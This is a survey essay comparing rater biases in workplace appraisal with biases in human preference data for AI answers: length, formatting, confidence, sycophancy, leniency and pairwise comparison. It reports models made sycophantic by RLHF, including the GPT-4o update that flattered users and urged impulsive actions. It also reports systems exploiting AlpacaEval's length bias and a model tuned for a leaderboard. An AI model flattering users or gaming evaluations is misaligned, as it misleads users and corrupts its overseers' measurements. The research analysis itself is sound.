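Presentation seems to matter a great deal. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. Answers 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred formatted answers and answers that took longer to load. The researchers guess that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but they say an unmeasured factor could explain the preference.

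Formatting has an effect even when length is equal. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, examined seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They used software to find recurring differences between the paired answers, a language model to describe each difference, and a regression to estimate how much it changed an answer's chance of winning when length was held constant. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, though the researchers estimate that 18% of that dataset's raters preferred paragraphs.

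These effects are correlations. The study also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so it can't show whether formatting makes false answers look true. Asking raters for their reasons doesn't settle this either. When participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) rated the importance of various reasons for their choices on a 100-point scale, good writing and coherence averaged 82.5 and factual content 79.3. But a rater influenced by halo would sincerely believe that the well-written answer was also the factual one.

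*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides better evidence from an experiment in which people compared pieces of legal work of known relative quality. The better piece was often longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse piece to reverse the difference in length, and returning raters judged 300 such pairs. Suppose, for example, that raters chose the better piece 80% of the time when it was longer and 40% when it was shorter. If length helps as much in one case as it hurts in the other, its effect is half the difference, or 20 points, and quality accounts for only 10 points of the original 30-point advantage over chance. The researchers attributed about 66% of the advantage in their real data to length. Lawyers have good reasons to value thoroughness, and rewriting a text changes more than its length, but it is hard to attribute the whole effect to good judgement when the longer piece was designed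 to be worse.

### Confidence

In several experiments, raters were asked directly about correctness, and tone affected their judgments. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with authority. One group of raters marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third scored how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. Raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers.

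Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' judgements are not a perfect standard, but general carelessness among raters is hard to reconcile with the two groups disagreeing about which answers had more errors. Assertiveness scores also correlated with overall quality scores at .68. Different people gave the two scores, so no individual rater can have carried an impression from one to the other, and either assertive answers really were better or they impressed raters in general.

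It can be sensible to trust a confident speaker. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI system over several turns, with hedges added only to the turns where it was wrong. The hedges reduced people's acceptance of wrong turns from 59% to 34% and lowered their estimates of correctness by 17 points. Tone improved their judgement because it matched whether the system was right. When the hedges instead followed the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of them were on real errors, and the effects were not statistically significant.

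A model trained on preference data can learn to drop hedges whether or not they are accurate. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. They warn that a model trained on such choices may learn to avoid all uncertainty rather than to be helpful where it can. But PRISM participants, who often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, were less likely to choose answers that asserted a definite opinion.

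### Separate scores and separate raters

An old suggestion for reducing halo is to score everyone on one quality before starting on the next. This does little to help a supervisor who remembers only an overall impression, because changing the order of the questions doesn't bring back the details. It may work better for raters of AI answers, who can reread the text for each quality.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that style influences an overall verdict more than small judgements. Participants reviewed annotations by a person and by an AI. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally often, but when they chose between the two sets as a whole, 43.9% preferred the AI's and 23.4% the person's. The researchers credit the AI's style and structure for this preference. They didn't test that explanation,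 and the AI's annotations may have been better in some way that the sentence scores didn't measure.

Asking for separate scores before the overall choice may not prevent halo. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters scored both answers on five attributes and then picked one. The strength of their preference correlated at .90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Raters may have based their choice on the scores, or a single impression may have produced both. Adding the other four scores didn't make a better reward model either. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4.

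Using different raters for different qualities stops one rater's overall opinion from influencing every score. At the imaginary firm B, this would remove the illusory halo entirely if each supervisor's likings were independent of the others', but it would not remove an impression that all the raters share. Hosking and colleagues already used separate groups, and the people who marked errors still trusted the assertive answers because they too could see the assertive wording. Dividing the work makes more sense if the factual questions go to people who can answer them.

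### Checking facts first

If raters use style because they can't tell whether an answer is accurate, the natural remedy is to help them check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a procedure in which raters classify each sentence of an answer as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, after searching the web or consulting an AI fact-checking assistant. They can skip sentences they can't evaluate.

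A fact-checking step addresses the cause of the problem more directly than separate scores or separate raters do. Hosking and colleagues found that raters agreed most about refusals, which anyone can spot, and least about factual errors, and the researchers noted that checking facts takes far more effort. But the checking step is slow, and an assistant that writes confidently could bring back the same bias. A good test would give raters an assertive and a cautious version of the same answer, with and without the checking step, and see whether the step removes the difference in reported errors.

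### Correcting for style afterwards

Developers can also leave the raters alone and adjust the results. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced the best-known method, style control, on the blog of LMSYS (2024). Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, and style control adds a term for each feature of style. With length alone, it looks like this:

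P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × d)

Here d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. The regression can estimate γ separately because a model's answers are longer than its rival's in some contests and shorter in others.

Suppose model A always writes 600 tokens and model B always writes 400, so d is 0.2, and A wins 60% of their contests. Without the correction, the difference in strength is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If contests among all the models give γ = 1.5, length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to an estimated win rate for A of about 53% if both models wrote equally long answers.

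Li and colleagues report that the correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth after a correction for length. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, the coefficient for length was 0.238 and those for headers, lists and bold type were all below 0.03. Movva and colleagues found 19 points for formatting on the same site, but they measured the three together and excluded questions with a right answer, which may explain the apparent conflict.

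Style control has the weakness that Murphy saw in attempts to suppress halo. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be better, for instance when a model explains its reasoning step by step. The regression can't separate deserved credit for length from undeserved credit, so it may remove both. Experiments like the one in *JudgmentBench* could help show how much credit to remove.

The correction also covers only the features someone thought to include, and developers have reason to look for ones it misses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking, at first left length and style uncorrected because people showed similar biases. Systems then exploited the ranking to a degree that human biases alone would probably not have allowed. LMArena first corrected for length and formatting, then added emoji and emotional tone in 2025 after newer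 models had become more expressive. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the ranking when the site also corrected for tone. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

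## Similarity: do raters favour those who resemble or agree with them?

A supervisor may think well of an employee partly because the two are alike. Psychologists have looked for such favouritism mainly between people of the same race, gender or age. An AI answer has no race or age, but it can agree with its reader, and a model trained on people's choices can learn to agree too readily.

### Race, gender and age in appraisal

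A gap between two groups' ratings shows favouritism towards similar people only when supervisors of each gender favour their own. If every supervisor scores women above men, women may do better work, or all supervisors may share a bias. If female supervisors score everybody higher than male supervisors do, they are more lenient.

The National Research Council reports signs of this pattern for race. Kraiger and Ford (1985) pooled 74 studies and found that supervisors gave higher ratings to employees of their own race. White raters placed the average white employee above 64% of Black employees, and Black raters placed the average Black employee above 67% of white employees. If race had no effect, both figures would be 50%. The employee's race accounted for 3.3% of the variance in white raters' scores and 4.8% in Black raters' scores.

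The percentages of variance describe the same gaps, though they sound negligible. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow a bell curve, 3.3% of the variance means that the group averages are about 0.37 standard deviations apart. The average member of the higher-scoring group then scores above 64% of the other group. A gap of that size could easily decide who gets a promotion when candidates are close.

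Ford and colleagues (1986) examined how much of the racial gap in ratings was due to bias, using 53 studies that included both ratings and a separate measure of performance, such as units produced or customer complaints. The gap was almost the same size in both, so they concluded that rater bias could not fully explain it. I would not rely too heavily on this, because customers who complain have biases of their own, and output can depend on who gets the better equipment. A real difference in performance also can't explain why white and Black raters favoured opposite groups, unless they were rating different employees. That is possible, since only 14 of Kraiger and Ford's 74 studies included raters of both races.

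Gender and age mattered less. Carson and colleagues (1990) pooled 24 studies and found that the gender of raters and employees accounted for less than 1% of the variance. Same-gender pairs had slightly higher ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. McEvoy and Cascio (1988) pooled 96 studies and found that the employee's age also accounted for less than 1% of the variance. They looked only at the employee's age, so their result can't show whether supervisors favour people of their own age. All of these reviews are more than 30 years old, and workplaces have changed since.

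### What similarity means for a text

Employees can also make themselves agreeable on purpose. Psychologists call this ingratiation, and it includes flattering the boss, doing favours and claiming to share the boss's opinions. If raters reward agreement, training makes a language model agree more often, whether or not it intends to please the rater or understands anything about them.

Raters don't seem to reward answers merely for resembling them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the PRISM data, in which participants had written short descriptions of themselves. They used software to measure how close each answer was in meaning to the participant's description. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, an increase of one standard deviation in this similarity lowered ratings by only 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, while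 an increase of one standard deviation in length raised them by 1.84 points. Participants also said that reflecting their own values mattered least of seven qualities, giving it an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 90 for helpfulness. The similarity measure is crude, though, because an answer can fit somebody's values without resembling their self-description.

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the facts or good judgement point the other way. Sharma and colleagues first documented in 2023 that raters favoured it in existing preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that in the 2023 study, answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred even after the researchers allowed for truthfulness and other qualities.

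Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that confirms it. Only the second explanation involves similarity between the rater and the answer, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

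### How biased labels make a model more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training on such choices makes a model agree more. Take a single prompt in which the user states a false belief. Before RLHF, the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user. Let r be an answer's reward and β, as before, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this weight.) Let M(agree) be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, counting each by how often the model gave it before RLHF, and let M(correct) be the same average over the corrections. If training runs all the way to the optimum, then:

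odds of agreeing after RLHF = odds before × M(agree) / M(correct)

The model becomes more sycophantic on this prompt exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct).

Suppose the model starts by agreeing with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. After training, it agrees 41% of the time with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 0.25. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training would barely change.

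When the penalty is heavy, training changes the model only slightly and favours whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. With a lighter penalty, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 5. Corrections then average only 0.25, so training with the heavier penalty (β = 2) makes the model agree slightly more. With the lighter penalty (β = 1), the excellent corrections reduce the odds of agreeing by about two thirds. A few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can likewise make the model agree more, even if corrections score higher on average.

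The rewards come from raters' choices. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, let P be the proportion of raters who prefer the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, B equals the average reward for answers that agree with the user minus the average reward for answers that correct the user. Gentle training then increases sycophancy if and only if B is positive.

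Raters can prefer agreement most of the time and still produce a negative B. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds for the two groups are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, so their weighted average, B, is about −0.09, and gentle training would reduce agreement.

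Real choices don't fit the formula exactly, so the paper also proves a version that allows for error. If all the proportions, real and predicted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any B above 0.22 still guarantees that agreement gets a higher reward on average. Raters would pass that threshold if they chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time for every pair, which is a fairly mild bias.

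Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As predicted, choosing from more answers increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

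The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the theorems. The two sets of answers came from different hidden instructions, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or more confident, and the researchers didn't control for length. The reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The experiment also started with reward models that were already trained, so it can't show how much of the preference for agreement came from the raters.

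### The GPT-4o rollback

An update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, showed that the problem can reach the public. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

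The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives too much focus on short-term feedback as the cause. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks, so we don't know how much they contributed.

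Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' choices between two answers, so if users like being agreed with, the trial would reward the same fault as the training. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block releases over such concerns, even when user trials look good.

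### Do raters' backgrounds change their labels?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did.

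These percentages can't be compared directly with the 3.3% and 4.8% from appraisal, which are shares of variance. They come from a regression for ordered categories, and such models usually describe changes in odds. If this one does, a 44% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of giving a high score to 59%. With two equally large groups, that difference would account for only about 1% of the variance, less than race did in Kraiger and Ford's studies. People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between .33 and .44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

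Small differences in labels can still affect a model. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. The models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 5.0 percentage points on emotional awareness, and those trained on white and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.7 points. The models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points on toxicity.

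Raters' backgrounds seem to matter more when the text concerns a divisive subject. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. Their political ideology was associated with whether they called a post speculation, with a Cramér's V of .27 (a measure of association from 0 to 1). Squaring V for a yes-or-no label gives the share of variance accounted for, which is about 7% in this case. The association between party affiliation and the label "conspiracy" was much weaker, with a V of .07, or about 0.5% of the variance.

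A rater's background can have a large effect on some items but a small effect overall. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which studied sexism labels on tweets, estimates that Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of white raters of calling a tweet sexist, while differences between the tweets explained 92% of the variance. If white raters had a 50% chance of calling a borderline tweet sexist, Black raters would have an 85% chance. For a tweet that almost nobody finds sexist, the chance might be 0.1% for white raters and about 0.5% for Black raters. Gender and age had no significant effect. Both of these projects collected labels for content, and background may matter less when raters choose between two chatbot answers.

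Kraiger and Ford measured how appraisal scores varied with the race of the person judged. Raters of AI answers all judge the same anonymous texts, so differences between groups of raters must come from the raters' experiences, values or understanding of the question. To detect differences in understanding, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning, a method from psychological testing for finding questions that people from different groups answer differently even when they are alike on whatever the test measures.

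For chatbot answers in general, knowing who the rater is has so far done little to help predict which answer they will prefer. Chen and colleagues tried to predict PRISM participants' preferences from what each person had said they wanted and how they had rated other conversations. This personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of raters in general, even though about 60% of the conversations were about values or controversial topics. Participants did differ consistently, especially in how much they liked longer answers, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well.

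### Four remedies

Appraisals can rarely hide the ratee's identity, because supervisors know their staff. In AI feedback, raters often don't know which model wrote an answer. The user's identity matters more, and it may need to be hidden from the model. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), models shifted their political answers towards the politics in a user's biography, while the user's race, gender, age and education had small and uneven effects. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. Withholding such details would give the model fewer cues for agreeing with the user, but it would also remove information the model may need to answer well.

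A mixed panel can cancel out raters' own opinions. Suppose raters who share the user's view choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 20% of the time. A panel split evenly between them chooses it 50% of the time, so B is zero. But if raters also want to be kind to the user, the figures might be 90% and 40%. The same panel then chooses agreement 65% of the time, and B is 0.62. Balancing the prompts between left and right doesn't fix this, because a model can learn to agree with both sides. A politically balanced panel also doesn't protect against a misconception that most people share, for which knowledgeable raters would be more useful.

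Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since a prompt writer who holds a false belief has an obvious reason to like hearing it confirmed. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) gave answers from 100 PRISM conversations to outside raters, about nine for each answer. The outsiders' scores for written answers averaged only 0.41 points out of 100 above the prompt writers' scores, a difference well within chance. But the conversations were all innocuous, and similar averages don't show that the two groups preferred the same answers. A proper test would have prompt writers and outsiders compare answers that agree with a false belief in the prompt with answers that correct it.

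Removing the user's opinion from the prompt addresses the cause more directly. In one of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think the answer is yes. If raters see only the question, they can't side with the user, though they may hold the same mistaken belief. The answers have to change too, because an opening such as "you're basically right" reveals the user's opinion. But training only on neutral questions wouldn't teach the model to disagree politely. To address this, a developer could collect raters' choices on the neutral version, then use them to train the model on the version with the opinion, adapting the answers to fit.

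Developers can also leave the labels alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with a false belief is to subtract a penalty from every agreeing answer:

penalty = β × ln(M(agree) / M(correct)), or zero if this is negative

In the example where agreement earned 0.5 more, the penalty is 0.5, and the model still agrees 30% of the time, as it did before RLHF. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer endorses a belief only by what it emphasises. A model in training may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Finally, the method requires knowing which beliefs are false, because otherwise it would also penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right.

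## Lenient and severe raters, and what comparing answers does about them

Some raters are generous or harsh about everyone and everything they judge. This does little harm when one rater scores everybody, because the order stays the same, but it can decide who comes out ahead when different raters score different people. AI developers mostly avoid this problem by asking one rater to choose between two answers. The rater's generosity doesn't affect the choice, but there is then no record of how good either answer was.

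### Four faults in a set of scores

The table shows how two invented raters might score four AI answers on a seven-point scale. It also lists the score each answer deserves, which nobody knows in practice.

| Answer | Deserved score | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Omar is lenient because he scores every answer higher than it deserves. A severe rater would score them all too low. Ruth's average is correct, but she gives the best and worst answers nearly the same score, which is called range restriction. Psychologists call her kind central tendency because her scores cluster around the middle of the scale. A rater who gave all four answers a 6 or a 7 would show both leniency and range restriction.

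Suppose Omar scores only the first answer and Ruth only the fourth. Both answers get a 4, although one deserves a 2 and the other a 5.

*The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency* (McNeal, 2019) reports that in 1922 Kingsbury warned employers about "high markers" and "low markers". He advised them to compare each rater's scores with the organisation's average, though a supervisor with an unusually good team would look lenient by that test. In 1954 Guilford argued that leniency is a stable characteristic of the rater, not merely a product of the form. Predicting who will be lenient is hard. McNeal expected strong performers to judge others more harshly, but data from a multinational healthcare company did not support this.

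People who score AI answers differ from other judges in the same way. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for answers by a small early model. Human raters gave many answers a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. We can't tell whether the people were lenient or the AI judge was severe.

Experts differ too. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting, in three panels of five, to score 50 paintings each from 1 to 5. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each specialist's scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Each panel saw different paintings, which may explain some of the variation. But every set included good, middling and poor work, and the specialists could look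 at example paintings for the score levels throughout.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose one rater judges answers A and B. We can split each score much as we split Omar's score for Dana:

score(A) = quality(A) + level + taste(A) + error(A)

score(B) = quality(B) + level + taste(B) + error(B)

Quality is what raters in general think of the answer, level is the rater's general leniency or severity, and taste is how far the rater's view of this answer differs from other people's. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

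score(A) − score(B) = [quality(A) − quality(B)] + [taste(A) − taste(B)] + [error(A) − error(B)]

The rater's level is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when the two answers are compared. The rater's tastes cancel out only if the rater likes both answers more than other people do, or less, by the same amount.

Suppose A is a short answer of quality 4.5 and B is a long answer of quality 4.0. Ines is severe by 1 point and has no special tastes, so she would score them 3.5 and 3.0 and picks A. Omar is lenient by 2 points and likes long answers 0.8 points more than other people do, so he would score them 6.5 and 6.8 and picks B. They choose differently because of Omar's taste for length, not because of the 3-point difference in how leniently they score.

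Comparing answers also mostly removes range restriction. A rater who squeezes all scores towards the middle will still put the better answer ahead if allowed to choose between the two rather than having to give both a 4. The rater's overall leniency or severity would also cancel out if the developer subtracted one answer's score from the other's, as long as the same person scored both.

Comparing answers therefore removes only part of a rater's influence, and among the supervisors in Jackson and colleagues' data it would have removed the smaller part.

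Votes on Chatbot Arena show a change in level that left the comparisons alone. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Instead of picking an answer, voters could call a tie or say that both were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet throughout 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. (It had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.)

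Harder questions, which could also make more answers look bad, don't seem to explain all of the rise. It was still about 1.6 points a month after the researchers allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.3 points a month for easy prompts in English. The same voters, identified by their internet addresses, became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The most likely explanation is that better models raised people's standards.

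### Rankings and forced distributions at work

Louis Thurstone gave comparisons a mathematical basis in 1927 with his law of comparative judgement. He assumed that how good something seems to a person varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 for both A and B, and ρ is the correlation between them, then:

P(A chosen) = Φ((average for A − average for B) / √(2 − 2ρ))

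Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. (The Bradley-Terry formula uses a similar curve.) If A is better by 1 and the two impressions vary independently, the person chooses A 76% of the time. If ρ is .5, perhaps because the person's mood affects both impressions, the figure rises to 84%. A mood cancels out, as leniency does, to the extent that it affects both items equally.

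Some evidence from appraisal research favours comparison. The National Research Council cites Nathan and Alexander's 1988 review of clerical jobs, in which ability tests correlated .34 with supervisors' ratings, .51 with their rankings and .54 with samples of actual work. On this evidence, rankings were related to ability almost as closely as work samples were.

Removing leniency can't explain most of that difference. Suppose leniency makes up 17% to 22% of the variance in ratings, as it did in Jackson and colleagues' data from one manufacturer, and has nothing to do with ability. Removing it would then raise a correlation of .34 to between .37 and .39. Rankings may also help by making supervisors draw distinctions they would otherwise hide by giving everyone the same score. The two figures may come from different workplaces, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the format.

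Later researchers tried to build comparison into the rating form. Richard Goffin and colleagues developed the relative percentile method, in which a supervisor places each employee on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is average. In their studies, it has generally performed better than absolute scales. In 2001 Walter Borman and colleagues tested a computerised scale on which the rater chooses which of two statements about work behaviour better describes the employee, and the computer uses that choice to select the next pair. When people rated videos of office workers, this scale produced 23% to 37% less measurement error than conventional scales, though the gain in accuracy was small. It compares statements about one person, so a lenient rater can still pick the kinder statement.

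A forced distribution is a cruder remedy. The employer decides in advance what share of staff may receive each grade, so a supervisor can't give everyone the top one. The obvious problem is that teams differ. Suppose an employer assigns people to teams of ten at random and requires every team to name one person in the company's bottom tenth. Only about 39% of teams will have exactly one such person, while 35% will have none and 26% will have two or more. A forced distribution also gives employees a reason to undermine colleagues they need to outrank. Microsoft dropped its forced distribution in 2013.

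AI answers can't undermine one another, so that problem doesn't carry over. Comparison also suits them better. The National Research Council notes that employers typically use ranking where several people do the same job, and two answers to one prompt always meet that condition. But the false assumption about teams does carry over, because a rater who must choose a winner is applying a forced distribution to two answers, even if both are excellent or both are terrible.

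### The better of two bad answers

Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not correct in any wider sense, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. But the reward model can't learn from these comparisons how good either answer is, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. Comparisons within each prompt therefore can't show whether the language model did better on one prompt than on another.

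This can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which model A corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, while model B makes small improvements worth 0.2 points each on two other prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far better overall. They prove that no method using only such choices can always find the best model. Counting how many raters prefer an answer doesn't solve this, because nearly all of them will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, just as they will prefer one without dangerous advice.

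As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The payments were hypothetical, and the labellers said the extra question added 6% to 10% to their time. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. That is a weak test, because the first model had been trained on the same kind of label, but Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on separate tests. Asking for amounts brings back one problem that choices had removed, because some people offer more for everything. To correct for this, they suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts.

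Researchers disagree about whether pairs of bad answers make poor training data. *AIR* (2025) compared groups of pairs with similar gaps between the two answers' scores. Models trained on pairs whose better answer scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better across several benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose better answer scored 6 or less. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found much smaller and inconsistent differences between pairs of good answers and pairs of bad ones. However, the two answers in each of its pairs had identical scores, so there was little to learn from either group. *AIR* seems the better guide, and it suggests that developers should at least let raters reject both answers. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues offered raters the option "Neither response is valid" and left those verdicts out of training.

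### Ties, order and contrast

Raters also differ in how often they call ties when making comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues' specialists compared paintings, some never called a tie, while others called one in up to 25.7% of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, ties are most common between evenly matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for the closest pairs and warns that discarding ties makes models look easier to tell apart than they are. Wang and colleagues did not let raters call two valid answers equal, because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences. This may reveal real preferences, but it may also make raters who have no preference choose at random.

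The order of the two answers can also affect which one raters prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second answer also received the higher helpfulness score more often, so stronger models may have appeared second more often. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found almost no preference for either position in a successor dataset of about 40,000 pairs, with an average of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. In Zhao and colleagues' study, by contrast, every specialist chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, and one did so 70% of the time. Unless the better paintings were more often labelled A, the specialists had a sizeable bias. Showing each pair in random order stops such a bias from favouring one model, though the bias still adds noise.

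A contrast effect occurs when an item looks better or worse because of what the rater saw just before it. An average employee may seem impressive after a poor one. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after reading several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective. But Chen and colleagues found no sign that voters on Chatbot Arena became harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. This is a fairly good test because Chatbot Arena, not the voters, selected the models. It suggests that people's standards rise slowly with experience rather than jumping from one answer to the next.

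### When choices and scores disagree

In a 1971 experiment that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may choose A over B but give B the higher number when they value each separately. If this happens with AI answers, which answer a model learns to imitate depends on whether raters compare the answers or score them separately.

Bansal and colleagues looked for such reversals by collecting scores and choices for the same 500 pairs of answers. They report that the two formats disagreed for about 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs, though that is about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner. Ordinary disagreement between people probably explains many of these reversals. Even when everyone was comparing answers, a fourth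 person agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement.

HelpSteer2-Preference also has both scores and choices. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. This looks more like the effect of too coarse a scale than a contradiction. With only five levels, two answers can both deserve a 3 even though one is slightly better.

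Slight preferences are also less stable than strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people repeated 75 comparisons in a second session and picked the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for answers they had called slightly better. The researchers then used only the stronger preferences to test models.

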